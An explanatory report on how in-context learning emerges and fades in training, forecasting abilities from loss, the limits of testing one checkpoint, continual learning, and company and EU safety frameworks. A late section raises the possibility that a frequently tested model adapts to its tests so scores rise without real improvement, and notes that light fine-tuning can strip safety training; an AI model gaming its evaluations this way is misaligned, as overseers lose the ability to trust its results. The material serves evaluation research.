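In associative recall, repetition in the training data made ICL emerge earlier, even though the tests contained no repetition. ICL emerged about four times as fast when the query's pair recurred within a sequence, and about twice as fast when two tokens served as the query more often than the rest across the training set. The toy model suggests that the second kind of repetition helps because the weights quickly learn to handle the frequent item, which draws attention to the right position and then speeds up learning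 about all the other items.

But too much repetition led the models to strategies that didn't generalise. For instance, if the query's pair appears at least twice in a sequence, a model can choose the most frequent value, which fails when every pair appears once. With heavy repetition, test accuracy sometimes began to rise only late in training. The training loss always fell faster with more repetition, so a developer watching only that loss would have missed the problem.

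In associative recall, a larger vocabulary delayed ICL, whereas in the 2022 study more classes favoured ICL over IWL. Both results can hold, probably because memorising can't solve the recall task, so that experiment measures only how soon ICL forms. In the 2022 study's Omniglot task, either strategy could work, and more classes can slow the learning of both while still favouring ICL, if they slow memorising more.

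Some arithmetic makes this plausible, although neither study tests it. The number of random draws needed to see each of *N* characters *K* times is proportional to *KN* log *N*, so doubling *N* more than doubles the exposure needed for memorising. Doubling the vocabulary in associative recall multiplied the time before ICL appeared by only 1.7. The two figures come from different tasks, so the comparison is rough.

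### Which strategy comes first

The formula for memorising comes from Ku, Griffiths and Chan's *An Evolutionary Perspective on Modes of Learning in Transformers* (2025, revised 2026). They tried to predict which strategy a model starts with and which it ends up with. Their hypothesis comes from evolutionary biology. Water fleas grow a protective helmet when they detect chemicals from predators. This flexibility helps when conditions vary and the cue is reliable, as ICL should when tasks vary and the prompt is accurate. When conditions stay the same for generations, selection can fix a trait so that it develops without the cue. Ku and colleagues compare this to IWL in function, but not in mechanism.

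They used two tasks and varied two properties of the training data: how stable the task was from one training step to the next, and how reliably the prompt identified it.

In sinusoid regression, the prompt gives ten points on a sine wave and the model predicts another. Random noise in the points makes the prompt less reliable, and faster changes in the wave's height and position make the task less stable. In a modified version of Omniglot, each of the 1,623 characters has a label of 0 or 1. The prompt shows two labelled characters, one of which is the same character as the query. Some of the prompt's labels may be wrong, and the true labels may flip during training.

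Ku and colleagues tested which strategy a model used by giving it prompts that conflicted with the current training task and measuring whether its answer was closer to the one implied by the prompt or the one stored in its weights. After 50,000 training steps, models trained on stable tasks mostly relied on their weights, while those trained on changing tasks followed the prompt, as long as it was reliable.

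The strategies appeared in a different order depending on the task. On Omniglot with fixed labels, models started with ICL and gradually moved to IWL. On sinusoid regression with moderate stability, they started with IWL, and ICL came later.

Ku and colleagues attribute the order in which the strategies appear to how hard each one is to learn. On Omniglot, memorising 1,623 labels takes many examples, while attention can easily compare two characters. With sine waves, a network can quickly store one wave in its weights, but working out a new wave from ten points requires a complex circuit. They measured the difficulty of each strategy by adding up the loss over a whole training run on data that strongly favoured that strategy. ICL was easier to learn on Omniglot and IWL was easier on sinusoid regression, which matches the order they observed.

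They then tested this explanation by making memorising easier. In a setting with fairly stable labels and 95% reliable prompts, a model trained on all 1,623 characters relied mainly on ICL throughout. When they cut the number to 100, the model started with IWL and only later switched to ICL. Both models ended with ICL because the data were equally predictable, but the order in which the strategies appeared changed, as the explanation predicts. This is better evidence than the match between measured difficulty and observed order, because the experimenters changed the difficulty themselves.

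This method has a practical drawback for forecasting, because measuring the cost took training runs as long as the ones it was meant to explain. The number of characters gives a rough estimate in advance, but nobody has a comparable count for most language model abilities.

In one exception, Omniglot models kept using ICL when the prompt was always right, even though the labels never changed. Ku and colleagues suggest that IWL was too hard to learn. The runs may also have been too short. They lasted 50,000 steps, while ICL in the 2023 experiments didn't peak until after 500,000. The networks and tasks differed, so the step counts aren't strictly comparable, but the models' preference for ICL might still have changed with more training.

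### Forecasting from scale and loss

Scaling laws relate a model's size, data and training length to its average performance, which improves predictably even when individual abilities seem to appear suddenly.

Researchers dispute whether abilities really arrive all at once. The work that Zucchet and colleagues review includes *Are emergent abilities of large language models a mirage?* (2023), in which Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo attribute much of the suddenness to the choice of metric. If a ten-token answer counts only when every token is right, and errors are independent, then raising accuracy per token from 50% to 80% to 95% raises the share of correct answers from 0.1% to 11% to 60%. The score seems to jump, but a metric that gives partial credit would show that the model improved steadily.

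This can't account for every case. In the experiments on sparse attention, the loss, which is a continuous measure, stayed nearly flat and then fell. In *Emergent capabilities arise randomly*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) also trace sudden gains to the abrupt discovery of sparse attention patterns, in pretrained language models as well as artificial tasks. They find that the timing is partly random, so the best available forecast may be a probability, as with Reddy's small network.

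But most reports of sudden abilities in large models plot performance against total computation, which combines model size with length of training. Zucchet and colleagues, whose theory covers only training time, acknowledge that longer training, larger models or both could cause these jumps.

Another weakness of finer metrics as forecasting tools is that researchers can usually work out the right one only after the ability has emerged. Snell, Wallace and colleagues present a more direct method in *Predicting emergent capabilities by finetuning* (2024). They train existing models further on a particular task and use the results to predict whether larger models will be able to do it. This works for certain tasks, and the forecaster must think of the task in advance.

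In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, proposed loss as a common measure. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argues that progress in predicting data is key to understanding advances in AI, and reports OpenAI's measurements of log-perplexity for its own models. Log-perplexity is another name for the loss on text held out of training. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains that it is calculated by averaging the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each correct next token.

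According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), OpenAI gives a value of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. A value of 0.99 corresponds to a typical probability of 37% for the correct token, and 0.76 to 47%. OpenAI expects further transformative abilities at around 0.68 to 0.70, or about 50%.

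Turning this into a date requires predicting the loss. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for the evaluation organisation METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's figures. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. A fall from 0.76 to 0.69 would take a little over three years at the earlier rate and between five and six months at the later rate.

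The choice between these rates depends on why the curve bent. In a comment in *gw's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong user suggests that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years and then applied all the accumulated research at once. If so, the steep part is at least partly catch-up, and extending it would predict too much progress. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) reports the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the shape could be a measurement artefact. The blog's author doubts this but notes that OpenAI's held-out dataset is small.

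Even with a perfect forecast of the loss, we would not know which abilities a model would have at that loss. The same blog quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, as saying that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear where on OpenAI's scale. For example, OpenAI could identify the threshold of 0.76 for mathematics only after a model had crossed it. Raschka also points out that log-perplexity measures next-token prediction, not success at tasks, though he finds that it tracks perceived performance remarkably well.

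Forecasters can therefore reasonably use loss to estimate the next model's overall strength, but they have much less reason to trust it for any single ability, because ICL could fade in the small networks while the loss fell.

### The part that text statistics leave out

Almost all of this research concerns models that learn by predicting data. In the post *LLMs are not just statistical pattern matchers* (2025), Chan notes that such training is now only part of the process. The other major part is reinforcement learning, in which a model tries sequences of actions and receives rewards for good results. Chan gives the example of Grok 4, for which half of the training compute went to reinforcement learning. Chan also stresses that models now explore sequences of actions that never occurred in their pretraining data.

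Chan's post is about whether language models have any understanding, not about forecasting their abilities, but the point also limits what the earlier results can predict. If half of a model's training consists of pursuing rewards, then the burstiness and word frequencies of its training text are at most part of the cause of its abilities.

OpenAI's models show how much training after pretraining can add to a model's abilities. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, writes for Anthropic that loss can help forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but that loss does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) uses Kaplan's figures to compare GPT-4o with o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. Both have a loss of about 0.904, but they score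 127 and 142.5 respectively on Anthropic's internal index of capabilities. Don't Worry About the Vase observes that the loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, and concludes that OpenAI's progress in that period came almost entirely from later stages of training and the shift to reasoning models.

It is harder to say how much of this progress is due to reinforcement learning alone. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds that progress sped up at about the time developers began to use more reinforcement learning, but they also began to give models more computation per answer and have them write out their reasoning. An index based on the coding benchmark WeirdML showed no acceleration. That benchmark allows only five attempts and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on such conditions. If so,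 the choice of training tasks matters in reinforcement learning, much as the choice of text does in pretraining.

The effect of those tasks is harder to analyze in advance than the effect of a collection of text. During reinforcement learning, the model produces much of its own training data, and the data change as the model learns.

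## 2025 to 2026: What a test of one checkpoint shows

A developer who already has a model can test it instead of forecasting what it will do. But the result applies only to the checkpoint tested, because the model may lose some abilities and gain others with further training.

For example, suppose three evaluators each receive a different checkpoint of the 12-layer transformer from the main run in the 2023 study of fading. Each tests their checkpoint for in-context learning (ICL), knowing nothing about the other two checkpoints.

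| Checkpoint | ICL score | Tempting conclusion | Why it is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | near chance | This model can't learn ICL | ICL emerged later |
| At the peak | high | The model has ICL and will keep it | ICL faded with more training |
| Late | low again | This network and data don't produce ICL | They did, earlier in the run |

All three measurements would be accurate. The training loss wouldn't have revealed the mistakes, because it kept falling. Evaluators can make the same kind of mistake with language models, as the sudden swings in OLMo3-32B's scores on sums show.

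An ability that seems lost after a failed test may also be dormant and easy to restore. infinitefaculty's blog post *What are the real problems of continual learning?* describes studies of networks that did badly on an old task after training on a new one. The networks often still held the relevant information in their internal representations, and retraining the output layers recovered the old skill fairly easily.

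### What an ordinary test can miss

Testing more checkpoints helps only if the test can distinguish one strategy from another. In the 2023 experiments, the obvious test, which uses fresh data of the same kind as the training data, would have missed the change. Almost every training sequence was new to the network, so training accuracy was in effect already such a test, and it was perfect while ICL faded. The change would matter only to someone whose prompt contained information that the weights did not, such as a new label for a familiar character.

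Tests in which the prompt conflicts with the weights can reveal the change. Singh and colleagues tried an early version of the Flip test in 2023, using Omniglot images that a pretrained image network had converted into fixed vectors. With 12,800 classes, the transformer followed the swapped labels more than half the time at its peak, then less and less often. Performance on the standard ICL test did not visibly decline over the same period. The Flip test revealed the change earlier because the network had begun to rely on its weights when they conflicted with the prompt, but could still use the prompt when the weights held no answer.

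A low score on a conflict test doesn't prove that a model has lost the ability. In the two-layer network of 2025, the Flip score fell while the network could still use either strategy. So an evaluator also needs one test that the model can solve only from the prompt and another that it can solve only from its weights. Such tests are harder to build for language models, because the experimenters knew exactly which pairings their small networks had seen, and nobody has a comparable list for a model trained on web text.

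Singh and colleagues warn that ICL can disappear so gradually that a model's developers don't notice. They advise developers to track suitable measures throughout training, and sometimes to stop before the computing budget runs out, even if the loss is still falling. They say developers should decide this case by case. Stopping early gives up some in-weights learning (IWL), which was still improving in their runs after ICL had peaked.

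Language model developers already follow part of this advice. Singh and colleagues cite earlier work pointing out that developers typically include tasks that need ICL among those they use to tune training, so they would probably notice a steady decline on those tasks. The advice is less useful for abilities that nobody has thought to track.

### Released models with frozen weights

Someone who wants to know what a finished model can do should still test it. Once a developer releases a model and stops changing its weights, ICL can't fade any further, and the model's history doesn't affect whether the test was accurate.

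This objection is correct, but it applies only to models that have stopped changing. Developers also test intermediate checkpoints, partly because they need time to prepare safeguards before training ends. The remaining training can add new abilities or remove ones that the test found.

Anyone can fine-tune a model once its weights are public, so the version in use may differ from the one the developer tested. Fine-tuning on just eight questions made Gemini Nano 1 less reliable at following its prompt.

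Forecasts about a successor also depend on whether an ability persists as training continues. If a developer trains the next model for longer on similar data, the ability may be at a different stage of its rise and fall. A trend line through the final scores of several models would then mix the effects of size and training length, and could slope upwards just before the ability starts to fade.

### Models that keep learning

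In the talk *What happens after we solve continual learning?*, Chan makes a broader argument about testing models that change after deployment. The argument would apply even if no ability, including ICL, ever faded during training. Chan first gave the talk as a keynote at CoLLAS 2025, a conference on continual learning, and then at Harvard and Stanford in February 2026. It also formed the second half of a 2026 talk at ICML, a large machine learning conference.

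In continual learning, a model keeps updating as new data arrive. Chan sees this as desirable because a model could specialise, adapt to a changing world and build on what it had learned, whereas what it learns through ICL disappears after each use. Chan considers existing substitutes, such as retrieving documents or keeping written notes, incomplete. But Chan also argues that once models update continually, "much of AI evaluation and alignment goes out the window".

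Chan gives two examples. The first is model cards, which the slides compare to nutrition labels. They report how a model did on benchmarks and in adversarial testing before release. They describe a static model, so the results may no longer hold after the model learns something new, and the tests cost too much to repeat continually. The second is alignment training based on feedback, which rewards a model for answers that people or other AI systems prefer. This stage of training is also massive and expensive, and Chan says that developers can't do it repeatedly. Developers already do it for each new model, so the difficulty is doing it more often.

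How serious the problem becomes depends on how many models there are and on how often and how much they update. Chan offers two hypothetical scenarios and asks the audience whether they seem realistic. In one, every Fortune 500 company has a model that learns about its business and updates every minute, which would produce 720,000 new versions a day (500 × 1,440). In the other, half of all adults have a personal assistant that continually learns about their life and preferences. That would mean billions of different models, trained on data too private for most evaluators to inspect.

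Fine-tuning, which Chan calls a weak form of continual learning, already shows what can go wrong. The slides quote a finding that fine-tuning on harmless, widely used datasets can accidentally weaken a model's safety training. They also credit Jack Morris with training GPT-OSS-20b, an open OpenAI model, on a small collection of web pages until it behaved like a "base" model, one that has only learned to continue text. The first example is more worrying for continual learning because the damage was unintended. Neither shows how often everyday updates would do such harm.

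A continually learning model can also influence its own future training data. For instance, an assistant that recommends news will affect what its user asks about next, and then learn from those questions. Chan lists this feedback as one reason to expect a deployed model to encounter data unlike its training data, which can lead it to pursue the wrong goal.

There is some evidence that large models withstand updates better than small ones. According to infinitefaculty, size and pretraining greatly reduce catastrophic forgetting, in which new learning destroys old knowledge. Otherwise, the usual sequence of pretraining, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning wouldn't work. The post also says that most current systems don't keep learning, and that continual learning may not be necessary for any particular goal in AI. Chan agrees that forgetting is now less of a problem. But the fine-tuning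 examples suggest that a model can keep its knowledge and still lose its safety training.

### Cheaper tests and a stable core

A continually learning model that is tested often might adapt to the tests. Chan considers this especially likely when feedback is implicit and the evaluation becomes part of what the model learns from. The model's scores could then improve without its behaviour improving outside the tests.

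Chan suggests two partial remedies. Online classifiers check a model while it is in use, so they don't depend on a test before release. Some read the model's internal activity, and according to Chan's slides, these perform about as well as classifiers built from language models, with a fraction of the compute.

The other remedy is to test for invariance, a method called metamorphic testing. A model should give the same answer when its input changes in a way that shouldn't matter. Chan's example is a self-driving car, which should obey traffic laws equally by day and by night. If the laws change between 2025 and 2030, the correct behaviour changes too, but it should still be the same by day and by night. Evaluators can therefore use the test without an up-to-date list of right answers. The test can't replace such a list, because a car that ignored red lights both day and night would pass.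 Chan says that researchers have not yet applied either method to continual learning, and that the two are probably not sufficient.

For a more lasting solution, Chan turns to the philosopher W. V. Quine's "web of beliefs". In Quine's account, people readily revise beliefs at the edge of the web when experience contradicts them, but are reluctant to give up those at the centre, such as the rules of logic and fundamental values. A model might similarly learn new facts while its core beliefs stayed stable. The 2026 slides add evidence from brain research that the cortex learns quickly only when new information fits prior knowledge. Chan asks whether existing methods for preventing forgetting, such as replaying old training data or protecting important weights, could keep core beliefs unchanged.

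Networks may already have some of this structure. Chan cites research in which fine-tuning added only a shallow "wrapper" around existing circuits. If safety training is also such a wrapper, the behaviour that developers most want to protect lies at the edge of the web, which would help explain why a little fine-tuning can remove it. A stable core is useful only if it contains the right values, and Chan leaves open how to ensure this and how flexible a model's values should be.

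Chan also concedes that these problems could be avoidable if researchers solve continual learning "in the right ways". Keeping a model aligned while it learns is closely related to preventing forgetting and coping with unfamiliar data, which the field already studies. ICL might even help, because a model that can infer its current task from context may be able to update its weights more selectively. Chan presents results on this idea in the first half of the ICML talk, *In-context learning can mitigate catastrophic forgetting* (2026).

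### What developers have agreed to test

Current company frameworks and rules already provide for more than a single test at release. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) applies to the most capable models of Google DeepMind, Chan's employer. Rijo's *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI* (2026) reports that version 3.1, from April, was still the newest in late September. In the framework, Google commits to managing risks "on various checkpoints or versions of a model", before and after deployment, as appropriate.

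The most thorough test, a critical capability assessment, estimates how close a model is to thresholds for severe harm, for example through cyberattacks. Google conducts one before it first releases a new frontier model outside the company, except for some low-risk releases, such as those to a few trusted testers. It repeats the assessment for a later version only if that version is materially more capable and the increase could undermine the case that the model's risks are acceptable. As Rijo explains, versions built on the same foundational training run count as one model, so even a version with extensive later training may get only the lighter check.

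For that check, Google takes checkpoints from after a post-training run and compares them with the last one that had a full assessment. This is a sensible baseline because small changes can add up. But the comparison relies on features such as size and general benchmark scores, and Wen and colleagues found that benchmark scores can stay stable while a model switches between using its prompt and using its memory. Google may add lighter tests for dangerous capabilities, but doesn't commit to doing so every time. The check is also designed to detect increases in capability, so a model that had become less responsive to its prompt might not qualify for retesting, even if its safety depended on instructions in the prompt.

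Google also sets alert thresholds below the critical levels, to signal that a model may reach a critical level before its next full assessment. This buffer works best when abilities grow gradually, because an ability that appears abruptly after a long plateau could pass both the alert threshold and the critical level between two assessments. Google says it may test more often or adjust the thresholds if progress is too fast for the buffer.

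In the EU, the main text is the safety chapter by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. The code is voluntary, but developers can use it to show compliance with the EU's AI Act, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Its signatories include Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, while xAI signed only the safety chapter. The Commission has been able to enforce the underlying rules since 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

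Signatories agree to run lighter evaluations throughout a model's life, at trigger points they define by measures such as time, training compute or stage of development. They must justify these points, but the code doesn't fix the intervals. They also monitor models after release and carry out a full risk assessment at least before putting a model on the market. When they judge whether a risk is acceptable, they leave a safety margin for improvements in capability after the assessment.

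The grounds for reassessment are broader than Google's and cover material changes in a model's capabilities, in its propensities (how it tends to behave) or in what its surroundings allow it to do. Further post-training can be a reason to reassess. So can new tools or more computation per answer, which can make a model more capable without changing its weights. For their most capable models, signatories also update their reports to the EU's AI Office at least every six months, unless nothing relevant has changed, a more capable model is due within a month, or the model counts as similarly safe to one already assessed.

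The code also calls for signatories to estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier any of their models has reached, and to explain their assumptions. They may give a range of dates or a probability distribution, which suits the evidence on emergence better than a single date would.

These arrangements would be hard to apply in Chan's scenarios. If a developer deliberately makes a change that calls for a new report, it must complete a full assessment before offering the changed model on the market. That is feasible for a few releases a year, but not for a company model that updates every minute. It is also unclear whether something a model learns from its users counts as a deliberate change by the developer. If it doesn't, the code still requires an updated report after a material change, but only within a reasonable time after the developer becomes aware of it.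 By then the model may have changed again.
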